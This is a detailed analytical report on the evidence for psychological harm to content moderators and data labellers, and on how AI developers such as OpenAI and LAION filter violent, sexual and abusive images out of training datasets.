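The comparison group helps explain the gap between the questionnaire and interview results for PTSD. Four of its labellers and support workers also met the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, although only one person in the group had seen anything at work that could count as a trauma. Their scores must have come mostly from other events in their lives or from general distress, since poor sleep and low mood add points whatever their cause. Some of the moderators' scores presumably had the same causes, which were less likely to count in the interviews because those focused on moderation.

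The true rate could be far from 5.3%, because one case among 19 people is statistically compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 26%. The questionnaire's estimate is at the upper end of that range. These moderators were also unusually fortunate. Many were direct employees of a technology company, whereas most of the international sample earned $30,000 a year or less.

Gauthier and colleagues also report a very large difference in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms, which averaged 5.6 for moderators and 0.04 for the others on an 80-point scale. Much of this difference seems to come from the scoring. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators but just one of the other 26 people. That person scored 1, and the remaining 25 were evidently counted as zeros, including any who were sleeping badly or having nightmares about something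 else. Even the moderators' average was well below the level of a disorder.

The result for mood disorders is more worrying, although the evidence is thin. Three of the 45 people had a current mood disorder, and all three were moderators. If the job made no difference, this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The paper's own test gives 4%, but that kind of test is unreliable with so few cases. The paper also reports that moderators were 8.22 times as likely to have a mood disorder. An ordinary ratio can't be calculated when one group has no cases, so that number must rely on some adjustment for the zero and shouldn't be taken literally. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on mood disorders.

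The difference in lifetime depression is based on more people, 11 against 7. But "lifetime" includes the years before anyone took the job, and the paper does not report whether the depression or the job came first.

The labellers and support workers, however, were nearly four times as likely as the moderators to drink at a hazardous level, and their average score on the alcohol questionnaire was about twice as high. This difference had also disappeared three months later. By then three moderators had problems with cannabis and nobody in the other group did. With groups this small, a handful of people can create or remove a difference. It would be inconsistent to accept the mood-disorder result as proof that moderation causes depression but dismiss the alcohol result as chance.

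The comparison group isn't ideal either. Customer support can be a miserable job, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who do it may already be distressed, which would make moderation look less harmful than it is. The group's data labellers are also a poor guide to people who label violent images for an AI company, because the researchers chose labellers who did not expect to see distressing material. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no part in the design, analysis or publication.

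### How far to correct the depression figure

The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, produced many false positives in Seattle. None of the 26 labellers and support workers had a current mood disorder, but eight reached the cut-off, a false-positive rate of 31%. Research by Levis and colleagues suggests the rate should be about 13%. Eight moderators also reached the cut-off, and at least five of them did not have a mood disorder.

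The false-positive rate matters for the international sample, where 48.5% passed the questionnaire's cutoff for depression. If 370 of 1,000 moderators were depressed, and the questionnaire caught 78% of them, as Levis and colleagues found, it would flag 289 depressed people. If it also wrongly flagged 31% of the rest, as it did in Seattle, it would flag another 195, for a total of 484. A true rate of 37% could therefore produce roughly the observed result. With a false-positive rate of 13%, the true rate would have to be about 55%. The questionnaire would then miss more depressed people than it wrongly flagged, so a published rate can be too low.

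Neither correction is very reliable, since one depends on 26 people in Seattle and the other on studies of quite different populations. But they do show that the 48.5% figure is imprecise. They also show that it is misleading to compare it with the 2.2% to 10.4% that Gauthier and colleagues quote for depression in the general population, which would make moderators seem at least four times as likely to be depressed. On the same questionnaire, the rate was 30.8% among labellers and support workers who had never moderated anything, and the moderators in Seattle look only somewhat worse off than this group.

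### The diagnoses in Kenya

The most alarming numbers come from a legal claim against Meta and Sama by 185 people who moderated Facebook in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed the 144 who volunteered. He classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The moderators' lawyers filed his reports with the court in December 2024.

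He diagnosed more than 140 moderators with PTSD, anxiety or depression, and about 117 (81% of 144) had severe PTSD. News coverage often confuses the two figures and says that he diagnosed more than 140 with severe PTSD. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators' legal claim, went further and said that the work had traumatised "100 percent of hundreds of former moderators tested for PTSD". Only 144 were tested, and all of them were suing.

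According to court records described in Odongo's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026), at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills, and some reported that their marriages had broken down. Four developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies. Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause of the moderators' illnesses. In an affidavit quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he said that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

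A group like this can't show how common PTSD is among moderators. People who are ill have more reason to sue, and claimants know that a diagnosis helps their case. Even an honest claimant who has spent months preparing a claim about trauma may remember and describe symptoms differently from someone filling in a routine survey. The doctor was giving evidence for one side, and he had no comparison group of moderators who were not suing, or of Nairobi workers who had lost other jobs. Neither Stockwell nor Odongo describes how the doctor graded severity. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation.

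Assigning a cause a year later is also difficult. By then these people had lost their jobs in a bitter dispute. Some African moderators had come from regions at war and may already have been traumatized. A psychiatrist can ask about all this and reach a reasonable judgment, but can't establish from one later examination what someone's mental health was before the job.

The diagnoses still have some value as evidence, whatever the claimants' reasons for suing. If none of the 41 claimants who stayed away had severe PTSD, 63% of all the claimants would still have it. Sama had 260 moderators at the site when it made them redundant in 2023. If all of the roughly 117 severe cases were among those 260 and everyone else was well, 45% of them would have had severe PTSD. The real minimum is lower, because some claimants may have left earlier and nobody has published the total number who worked there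 over the four years. But unless Kanyanya was badly wrong about most of the people he saw, a very large number of people at this one workplace were seriously ill, whether or not the work caused it.

Among the 49 former Meta moderators in the African survey, 78% were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range for distress. The researchers found them through moderators' groups, and some may well be claimants in the same case, so the two sets of results could partly come from the same people and may not be independent.

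### People who leave, and people before they start

Almost everyone in the surveys by the Spence group and by Gauthier and colleagues was still doing the job. If illness makes people quit, surveys of current staff will miss many of those the work has harmed most. Suppose a company hires 100 moderators, 30 become ill because of the work, and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the 80 who remain would find ten ill people, or 12.5%, although the work had made 30% of the original group ill. One moderator whom Spence and Bifulco interviewed had noticed higher turnover among people who reviewed the most disturbing material.

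Unusually, Abdelkadir and colleagues reached moderators who had left the job. The 34 former TikTok moderators had an average distress score of 21.1, compared with 17.2 for the 44 current ones. Nearly half of the former moderators were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, compared with about a third of the current ones. The researchers interpret this as lasting trauma, and some interviewees said they felt worse after leaving.

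The survey can't separate that explanation from two others. The most distressed people may have been the ones who left, or the former moderators who stayed in the online groups may have been the ones still struggling. Losing an income probably matters as well. Across the whole survey, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not, slightly more than the gap between current and former TikTok staff. Under any of these explanations, the people who have left are worse off than those who stayed, and surveys that cover only current employees miss them.

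The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these researchers tested moderators before they started the job. People with a history of depression may be more likely to take the work, perhaps because they have fewer choices, and researchers who first test them two years later would then attribute their depression to the images. Recruits could also be healthier than average, in which case comparisons with the general population would understate the harm. The three-month follow-up in Seattle doesn't fill this gap, because everyone in it had already been working for at least three months when it began. Gauthier and colleagues recommend following moderators from their first days until they leave, and say their results don't prove that moderation causes illness.

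Employers could run such a study fairly easily, because they know whom they are about to hire and who has just resigned, while outside researchers have to guess. But employers also have reason to avoid it, since the results could be used in court. Spence and DeMarco note that much of the research on this workforce stays inside companies for reasons like this. Outside researchers must therefore use either a sample that an employer has let them see or one drawn from a population that nobody can define.

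### What rate the evidence supports

The best-supported estimate is that between a quarter and a third of moderators in general have at least moderate psychological distress in any given week. It is based on the survey at the entertainment company, where the researchers knew how many people had not responded, and on the less rigorous online survey. At African outsourcing sites the rate is probably above half. The evidence for that rate is weaker, but differences in how participants were recruited are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

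About a quarter of moderators also report enough symptoms to pass a cut-off for PTSD, and the rate was similar in both samples that Gauthier and colleagues studied. Probably fewer would be diagnosed with PTSD caused by their work. In well-paid American jobs the rate may be around one in twenty, although the data are also consistent with a much higher one. Nobody has a sound figure for outsourced moderators, who do most of the moderation, and the Kenyan diagnoses make it unsafe to assume that the American rate applies to them.

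It is even less certain how much of this the job adds. In Seattle, moderators were 11 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to pass the cut-off for PTSD, and the difference was the same for depression. These are the most direct estimates available of the extra harm, but because they are based on only 45 people, they are compatible with no difference or with one of more than 30 points.

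## Is it the images or the working conditions that do the damage?

The images and the working conditions probably both do damage, but not quite the same kind. A moderator who has intrusive memories of a beheading has them from watching it, regardless of pay. Depression can also come from the images, but it can come from quotas, debt or a bad manager too, and a questionnaire about general distress doesn't identify the cause. Researchers disagree about how much the amount of exposure matters, partly because they have measured different things.

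### How a picture can leave lasting symptoms

Someone who survives an attack in a car park may later panic in other car parks, because the brain has linked the place with the danger. People can also learn fear by watching what happens to others, which Gauthier and colleagues call social fear learning. In their example, a person sees a serious crash on television and then avoids the junction where it happened. Learning this way is usually useful because it teaches people about dangers without hurting them. It involves the amygdala, a part of the brain that also helps people learn from direct threats. However, it is less likely to cause lasting illness than being in danger oneself.

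A moderator is in no physical danger from a video of abuse, but can still come to associate fear with what it shows, which often includes something ordinary, such as a child or a bedroom. This would explain why the moderators Spence and Bifulco interviewed found that thoughts of abuse came back during sex or around children. One found sexual abuse of animals the hardest material to review because she had a dog. Another described her body as "very awake" after disturbing content, as if she were nervous for no reason.

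The images themselves can return as intrusive memories. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) describes brain-scan experiments in which traumatic images activated the brain's fear circuits, and this activation was linked to later flashbacks. Some people may be more prone to such memories. In Gauthier and colleagues' international survey, moderators who habitually thought in pictures had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms. How distressing the worst intrusive memory was mattered more than how many there were. One moderator in the Spence interviews became afraid to sleep because of the images, and slept two or three hours a night for a week.

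A couple of the interviewees avoided children, who reminded them of the material. Avoiding reminders brings relief, so people keep doing it, but then they never find out that the situation was safe. Others tried to keep their distance from the material itself, and one treated it like a television series to analyse. Another watched more of the material than the job required, so that the child in it was in some sense not alone.

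Beliefs change more slowly. Moderators see a very unrepresentative sample of human behaviour, and it is hard not to generalise from it. Some of the women interviewed began to suspect men in general of abusing children or watching abuse. One interviewee said, "my joy has been taken away from life", though not in a very serious way. Pauline, a former Meta moderator in South Africa, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that she gave up evening walks and Uber after removing footage of rapes and murders of women. Violence against women is a real problem where she lives, so her fear wasn't simply a distortion. But the job had changed how she judged everyday risks, and leaving it doesn't automatically undo that.

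Harmful images affect some people much more than others. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4% of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. Moderators see far more than one such event, so their risk may well be higher, but something besides exposure must affect who becomes ill.

### Does more exposure mean more harm?

Three surveys found more distress among moderators who saw distressing material more often. The clearest figures come from the entertainment company that Spence and DeMarco studied. These are average scores, where higher means worse:

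| How often moderators saw distressing material | Psychological distress (0 to 40) | Secondary trauma (17 to 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 16.9 | 51.5 |
| Weekly or monthly | 12.7 | 42.8 |
| Less than monthly | 12.3 | 42.6 |

Moderators who saw distressing material every day were worse off than the rest, but those who saw it every week or month were barely worse off than those who hardly ever saw it. Perhaps people can recover if they have a few days between bad images, or perhaps the company gave daily exposure to people whose jobs were worse in other ways.

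The earlier online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found a similar association, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that a supportive workplace protects people from the effects of the images. That may be true, but their analysis doesn't establish it, because they treated support as a separate influence and didn't test whether exposure did less harm to people with supportive colleagues. Moderators who see the worst material may also withdraw from their colleagues, in which case adjusting for support would hide some of the harm the images do.

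In the African survey, Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for gender, platform, time in the job and several other factors. Each step up a seven-point scale of exposure, from "rare" to "multiple times a day", was associated with 0.9 more points of distress (p = 0.016). Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 5.4 points, a little more than the four-point gap between former moderators who had found other work and those who had not, so exposure and unemployment both seem to matter. The analysis also adjusted for drug or medication use, which may itself result from exposure, so the true effect could be larger.

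Moderators reported their own exposure in all three surveys, which is a weakness because someone who is already traumatised may find more of the day's posts distressing and so report more exposure. To limit this, respondents to the online survey were asked about things that "the average person might find upsetting", but they still had to judge what the average person would feel.

Long-term studies of moderators are scarce (*Wellbeing-Centered UX*, 2025), so researchers often use evidence from other groups. Studies of the general public also link more viewing to more symptoms. After the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* found average symptom scores of 15.1 among people who watched coverage for under two hours a day, 19.1 at two to four hours and 22.3 above four. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, a study of the October 7 attacks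 in Israel, found that each step up on its scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with 25.9% higher odds of PTSD. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Holman and colleagues found that people who saw bloody images more often had worse symptoms six months later, after adjusting for their total hours of coverage.

These viewers differ from moderators because they chose what to watch and may have feared another attack. Holman and colleagues also found that exposure predicted distress, which in turn predicted more exposure after the next tragedy. They adjusted for earlier mental health problems where they could, which makes it less likely that the whole association comes from anxious people watching more. The Boston result also suggests that hours alone are a poor measure of exposure, because they don't distinguish gore from ordinary news.

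### The case against dose

Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours spent on distressing material did not reliably predict either PTSD or depression symptoms, though several other factors did. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the symptom score changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

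| Predictor | PTSD, international | Depression, international | PTSD, Seattle | Depression, Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day on distressing material | .09 | .10 | .06 | .17 |
| Distress about the worst intrusive memory | .49* | .36* | .35 | .30 |
| Better workplace culture | −.06 | −.16* | −.11 | −.32* |
| Negative automatic thoughts | .67* | .74* | .39* | .72* |
| Recent life stress | .27* | .46* | .37 | .55* |
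| Avoidant coping | .31* | .30* | .15 | .34* |

Automatic thoughts are ideas, such as "I'm a loser", that come to mind without effort. Avoidant coping means dealing with stress through things such as denial, distraction or alcohol. The paper argues that the workplace and how each person responds affect the risk, often more than the amount of exposure does.

The table makes the case against dose look stronger than it is. The researchers point out that most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers limited it. If nearly everyone has a similar dose, a survey can't show much about the effect of a larger one. The study also included no moderators who saw distressing material only once a month, so it did not make the comparison that produced the big difference at the entertainment company. Daily exposure could be harmful even if three hours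 a day does little more harm than two.

A narrow range can't fully explain why hours predicted little, though. In the international sample, the average was three hours and the standard deviation was 2.2, so some people must have been well outside the usual range. The Seattle analysis also included the data labellers and support workers, who saw much less distressing material than the moderators.

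Even a "little" effect could still be meaningful. The international estimate for PTSD is compatible with anything from a 0.6-point decrease to a 1.9-point increase in the score for each extra hour a day. Four extra hours could therefore add nothing, or they could add nearly eight points on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 27.5.

The statistical model may also have hidden an effect of longer hours, because it controlled for the number of intrusive memories and the distress they caused. If longer hours cause worse memories, and worse memories cause PTSD, then controlling for the memories removes that harm from the estimated effect of hours.

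The strongest predictors may partly be symptoms. Distressing memories, avoidance and negative beliefs are part of PTSD itself, and a questionnaire about thoughts like "My future is bleak" predicts a depression score largely because both measure much the same thing. The researchers also tested work, personality and coping in separate equations, so they never compared negative thoughts directly with hours as predictors.

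The follow-up in Seattle was meant to help with this problem. Negative thoughts at the start predicted PTSD symptoms (.64) and depression (.68) three months later. Avoidant coping also predicted both (.50 and .34), and life stress predicted depression (.41), but none of the workplace measures predicted either. The PTSD results come from only about 25 people and the depression results from about 40, including the labellers and support workers. The equations also left out how ill people were at the start. People who are already depressed have many negative thoughts and are often still depressed three months later, so the link between the two may partly reflect depression that was already there.

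The workplace culture result is more useful because the link with depression appeared in both samples, though it is modest. In the international sample, moderators whose culture score was 20 points worse, on a scale from 13 to 91, scored about two points higher for depression, out of 27. Four more hours of distressing material went with about one more point, but that result could easily be chance. Depressed people may also judge their employer more harshly. The questionnaire mostly asked whether the company took wellness seriously, so it is a poor test of the effects of the low pay, quotas and expired work permits that moderators in Africa describe.

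*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports little agreement about what studies of reviewers should measure, which matters for the dispute over how the amount of exposure affects them. The evidence suggests that frequent exposure increases trauma symptoms and distress, but it doesn't show whether cutting exposure from four hours a day to two would help much. The evidence linking working conditions to depression and general wellbeing is stronger than the evidence linking them to PTSD. The three surveys that found more distress with more exposure did not find lower wellbeing, whereas the online survey linked wellbeing to supportive colleagues and to feeling able to take breaks.

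### A few hundred images, or several years

Someone who labels 300 violent images once to help train a filter, at 20 seconds each, would spend 100 minutes on them. A moderator who views distressing material for three hours a day, 220 days a year, would spend nearly 2,000 hours on it over three years, about 1,200 times as long.

If the dose of harmful images matters most, the labeller's risk should be far lower than the moderator's. If working conditions matter more, the labeller's risk should still be fairly low, because 100 minutes is too short for a quota or a hostile manager to wear someone down. The moderator's job is much more dangerous under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Less viewing should help if dose is the problem, but if working conditions are, a moderator with shorter hours and the same quotas and insecure contract could remain depressed.

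Neither explanation implies that a one-off job is harmless. Even one viewing may contribute to mental health problems, according to Holman and colleagues, and a one-off labeller doesn't have the few months that moderators typically need to learn to detach. Dividing 100,000 images among 300 people greatly reduces each person's exposure but gives many more people a chance of seeing an image they can't forget. Nobody has tested which arrangement does less harm overall. The job also may not be a one-off for the worker, since many people move from one labelling or moderation project to the next.

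Years in the job are a weak predictor of distress. The online survey found no association, and neither did Abdelkadir and colleagues. They did find lower wellbeing among people who had stayed longer, by about 1.5 points for each step on a four-step scale from under a year to over three years. People who couldn't bear the work may have left, so these results don't show that people get used to it without harm.

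### What makes the same image worse

Moderators often don't know what they will see next. Several of those Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed wanted software to sort posts into categories such as suicide or sexual violence, so they could prepare themselves. The request seems sensible, but the researchers didn't measure whether warnings reduce symptoms. A labeller who opens a folder marked "graphic violence" knows roughly what to expect, but someone rating supposedly harmless outputs from an image generator does not.

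Sound and motion probably make an image harder to forget. Holman and colleagues suggest that hearing a violent event may add to the shock of seeing it, and Gauthier and colleagues recommend testing changes to sound and picture that make material less vivid. Moderators may also need to replay a video to judge it, and so see its worst moment several times. But some of the people Spence and Bifulco interviewed were more disturbed by text than by images, so a still picture or a written description isn't necessarily easier to review.

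The effect on a viewer also depends on who is being hurt. *Trauma behind the algorithm*, an analysis of data work with violent content, distinguishes a fight between two evenly matched people from violence against someone much weaker, such as an adult beating a child. The first may shock a viewer, but the second is more likely to cause revulsion, and reviewers see a lot of it. Images can also be more distressing when the viewer is similar to the victim. Holman and colleagues surveyed Americans five days after the 2016 shooting at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando that was holding a Latin night. LGBTQ+ and Hispanic people had higher acute stress, and people who were both had higher stress still, partly because they watched more of the coverage. Moderators can't reduce that risk by watching less, and vendors often choose moderators for a region because they come from it.

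Moderators lack control over their work in several ways. They generally can't skip an item for being too graphic, and the interviewee with the dog still had to work on animal abuse. A psychologist quoted by Steiger and colleagues argues that companies offer yoga and counselling without considering how moderators are affected by not being able to get up from their desks. Nedum, a former TikTok moderator, said that even on breaks he couldn't watch football highlights or listen to music on his work computer, because the company blocked everything except the moderation system.

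Time pressure makes it harder for moderators to use the control they have. In the online survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. Guilt about breaks might be a symptom of distress, but quotas give people a practical reason for it. Accuracy targets can also discourage people from protecting themselves. Zeyneb, another former TikTok moderator, said that greying out part of an image made her miss violations, which lowered her score. Some of the moderators Spence and Bifulco interviewed found managers who had done the job themselves more understanding.

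Secrecy leaves people alone with what they have seen. One interviewee's grandparents thought she was a researcher, and on bad days she had to pretend even to her partner that everything was fine. Confidentiality agreements are only part of the reason. Zeyneb said people would judge her for watching such material and wouldn't care that it was her job. In the international sample, moderators who had talked about their work with more people had fewer symptoms of PTSD (−.21) and depression (−.17). Gauthier and colleagues did not find this in Seattle, and the link may exist because people who feel worse talk less.

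At the entertainment company, moderators who worried that counselling wasn't confidential had an average distress score of 16.9, compared with 11.8 for everyone else. That gap is slightly larger than the one Spence and DeMarco found between people who saw distressing material every day and those who saw it less than once a month. Distressed people have more to hide, so the worry may be a result of their distress as well as a cause of it.

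## Does filtering training data make people look at harmful images?

Filtering training data makes people look at harmful images, but usually far fewer than the filter removes. A developer needs people to label examples for a classifier, which can then sort the rest of the dataset automatically. The number of harmful images those people see depends mainly on how the developer picks the examples. Known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is an exception, because a developer can remove it by hash matching without any of its own staff viewing it.

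### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL-E 2

In 2022 OpenAI published an account of how it had filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content because, it said, the model would otherwise learn to produce such images on request and might produce them even for seemingly innocent prompts.

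OpenAI first wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred examples of images that did or didn't belong in it. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes. The company therefore used active learning, which means repeatedly choosing the images most likely to improve the classifier and asking people to label them. It chose these images in two ways.

One labelling procedure was meant to reduce the classifier's false alarms. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold so low that it flagged nearly every harmful image it could recognise, along with many harmless ones, and people then labelled the flagged images. If the classifier had mistaken a beach holiday photo for pornography, for example, a labeller would correct it. OpenAI said that, because there were so many false alarms, its labellers were "mostly labeling truly negative cases", meaning harmless images.

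The other was meant to find harmful images that the classifier missed, which people would never see if they only checked what it flagged. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back some of the labelled images as a test, to learn which harmful images it tended to classify as harmless. OpenAI then used a nearest-neighbour search to find the most similar images in its unlabelled data, and people labelled the results.

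The nearest-neighbour search probably showed people a larger share of harmful images. Each search started from an image that someone had already labelled violent or sexual, and similar images are more likely than most to be violent or sexual too. OpenAI didn't report the share. The harmful images that a classifier misses may be mild or unusual, so labellers may have seen more harmful images but not worse ones.

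Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifier on the whole dataset, again with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It was willing to lose harmless images because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

People could not realistically have done this by hand. If the dataset had 400 million images, 5% of it would be 20 million. One person looking at each for 20 seconds would need about 111,000 hours, or 63 years of full-time work.

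### How many harmful images would a labeller see?

OpenAI did not disclose how many images people labelled, how many people did the work or how many of the images were harmful, so any estimate has to be hypothetical. Suppose that 1% of the images in a dataset are harmful, and that a classifier flags 5% of the dataset, including every harmful image. One in five flagged images would then be harmful, so a person who labelled 10,000 of them would see about 2,000 harmful images.

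Most of the 10,000 images would be harmless, as OpenAI said of its own labelling, but 10,000 picked at random from the same dataset would include only about 100 harmful ones. OpenAI also said that its low threshold reduced the need for labellers to look at potentially harmful images. That is true compared with a stricter threshold, which would flag fewer harmless images, but not compared with random sampling.

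| Hypothetical source of 10,000 images to label | Harmful images seen |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the dataset | 100 |
| Images flagged by a classifier that flags 20% of the dataset | 500 |
| Images flagged by a classifier that flags 5% | 2,000 |
| Images flagged by a classifier that flags 2% | 5,000 |
| Nearest neighbours of missed images, if half are harmful | 5,000 |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of the dataset is harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful, a labeller reviewing images from a classifier that flagged 5% would see 200 harmful images instead of 2,000. OpenAI's account gives a rough upper limit of 5,000 harmful images in every 10,000 removed, because most of the images its final filter removed were harmless.

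Labeling 10,000 images at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, including 11 hours on the 2,000 harmful ones. A moderator who views distressing material for three hours a day, 220 days a year, would spend 660 hours on it, about 60 times as long as the labeler spends on harmful images.

The difference is smaller but still large when measured in images. The Guardian's *Meet Mercy and Anita* (2024) describes a Meta moderator in Nairobi whose employer expected a decision every 55 seconds during a 10-hour shift. That is about 650 posts a shift, or 144,000 in a year of 220 shifts. If one in five were harmful, which is only a guess, she would see about 29,000 harmful posts a year, more than 14 times as many as the labeller.

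The comparison changes if labelling is a permanent job. Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank* describes Monsumi Murmu, a worker in India who views up to 800 videos and images on an average day to train algorithms to recognise violence and abuse. At that rate she would finish 10,000 items in under three weeks and could view 176,000 in a year, more than the moderator in Nairobi. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* gives about 800 videos a day as normal for annotators, but it cites the same Guardian report, and one woman's upper limit is a poor guide to the average. Her case does show that a person who trains classifiers can be exposed to as much material as a moderator.

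### The 1,400 images from Sama

A developer can also pay a vendor to find harmful images. In February 2022, Sama, whose workers in Kenya were already labelling text for OpenAI, began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for the company. Some of the images were illegal under American law. OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample batch of 1,400 images, or about 56 cents an image, according to a billing document Perrigo reviewed.

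The document used OpenAI's internal codes for the images. C4 meant child sexual abuse. C3 included bestiality, rape and sexual slavery, and V3 meant graphic detail of death, violence or serious injury. OpenAI later said the batch also included C2, V2 and V1 images, which were presumably less severe.

Perrigo doesn't report how many people collected the images or how the work affected them. The price may indicate how long the work took, because it equals exactly 63 hours at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama for labelling text. That would be seven nine-hour shifts at 200 images a shift. The match could be a coincidence, since the pilot may have had a different rate. The collectors probably saw more than 1,400 images, because they would have had to open some that didn't fit.

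Sama said that its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work began. Sama's East African team took its concerns to the company's executives, who ended the pilot and gave notice on the rest of the OpenAI work. Sama also said that its staff dealing with the client had not vetted the request properly, and that it had dismissed individuals and introduced new checks on sales.

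OpenAI said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images. It said its pretraining filters did not need them and that it told its employees to avoid them. When Sama reported trying to collect such images, OpenAI replied that there had been a miscommunication and that it did not want them. The company said it then did not open or view the content, so it could not confirm whether any of it was C4.

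This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement to Perrigo, which confirmed that the images it received "included" C4. Perhaps the company was just repeating the labels on the delivery. The instructions might show whether OpenAI asked for C4 images or Sama misunderstood, but Perrigo doesn't quote them. Either way, leaving the files unopened protected OpenAI's staff but not the people who had already collected them.

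It is also unclear what the images were for. OpenAI said only that labelling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its tools safer. Perrigo described the project as apparently unrelated to ChatGPT and pointed out that OpenAI also builds image generators.

Two details suggest that the images were meant for a training-data filter. OpenAI mentioned its pretraining filters when it explained why it didn't need C4 images. The batch's 1,400 images also covered at least six categories, so they averaged at most about 230 per category, close to the few hundred that OpenAI used to start its DALL-E 2 classifiers. This evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't connect the batch to DALL-E 2 in particular. If OpenAI left the whole batch unopened, it may never have trained anything on these images.

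### Searching LAION-5B without looking at the images

LAION-5B is a public dataset with links to almost six billion images, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched it for CSAM. He could not legally do that by browsing the images. In Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), he explained what he did instead:

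1. He took links that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service. It fetched each image itself, so Thiel's team didn't have to download anything.
2. He sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with permission to view such material. Its staff looked at them, rejected any false matches and recorded the type of abuse, or that they could not tell the person's age.
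3. He used the confirmed images as starting points for a nearest-neighbour search. In one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images. Across the dataset there were hundreds of thousands.
4. He ran these through PhotoDNA. Images it didn't recognise went to a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which estimates how likely a new image is to be CSAM. He sent the links with the highest scores to the Canadian Centre.
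5. He compared fingerprints already stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel had to choose which images to check because PhotoDNA accepted only five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.8 billion links would take about 37 years.

OpenAI and Thiel both used nearest-neighbour searches. OpenAI's labellers looked at the similar images its search found, while Thiel had software check the results first and passed only the strongest candidates to people whose job already includes viewing CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the researchers did not view abuse content. The analysts in Canada did view it, and somebody also had to judge the images on the hash lists before the lists could be useful.

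LAION (2024), the non-profit that made the dataset, later cleaned it in the same way. It compared the hashes in its records with 16.2 million from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. These included the 1,008 that Thiel's study had identified as CSAM or likely CSAM, and LAION thinks most of the others had already stopped working.

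Removing adult material did involve looking at some images. LAION released two cleaned versions of the dataset. In the stricter one, it removed about 176 million links, most of them because a classifier had scored the images as probably unsafe. LAION chose the cut-off score by visually inspecting earlier versions of the dataset, but did not say how many images it inspected.

LAION says its count refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of links to suspected CSAM. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times the 1,008 he found, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000, partly because about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. LAION's count is within that range. But the count is an upper limit only for images that the two charities already knew about, and the exact fingerprints LAION used would have missed altered copies of those images.

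Datasets used to train filters can have the same problem. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to develop nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that image matching and manual review of NudeNet found nearly 680 images of minors that were known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 showed known victims.

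That is about one image in every thousand. LAION's cleaning found one suspected link in every 2.6 million, although the two searches did not count exactly the same things. A person who labelled 10,000 NudeNet images at random would see about ten of the images the charity identified. The charity searched only for material it already knew about, so the real number may be higher. Someone who agrees to label adult pornography may therefore see CSAM, without the preparation or legal protection that a hotline analyst has.

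### Who labels filter data now?

Developers have disclosed much more about how their filters work than about who labels the examples. OpenAI's 2022 account mentions "our labelers" but not how many there were, who employed them or what support they had. Perrigo found that OpenAI didn't name the vendors it worked with. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the next version of the generator, describes a classifier for finished images. Software produced most of the classifier's training labels, and people checked a sample of 1,024.

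More recent disclosures have not settled the question. Kale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI developers typically give only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms. Developers have a reason for some secrecy, since offenders look for ways around the safeguards, but that doesn't explain why they would withhold the number of labellers or their working hours.

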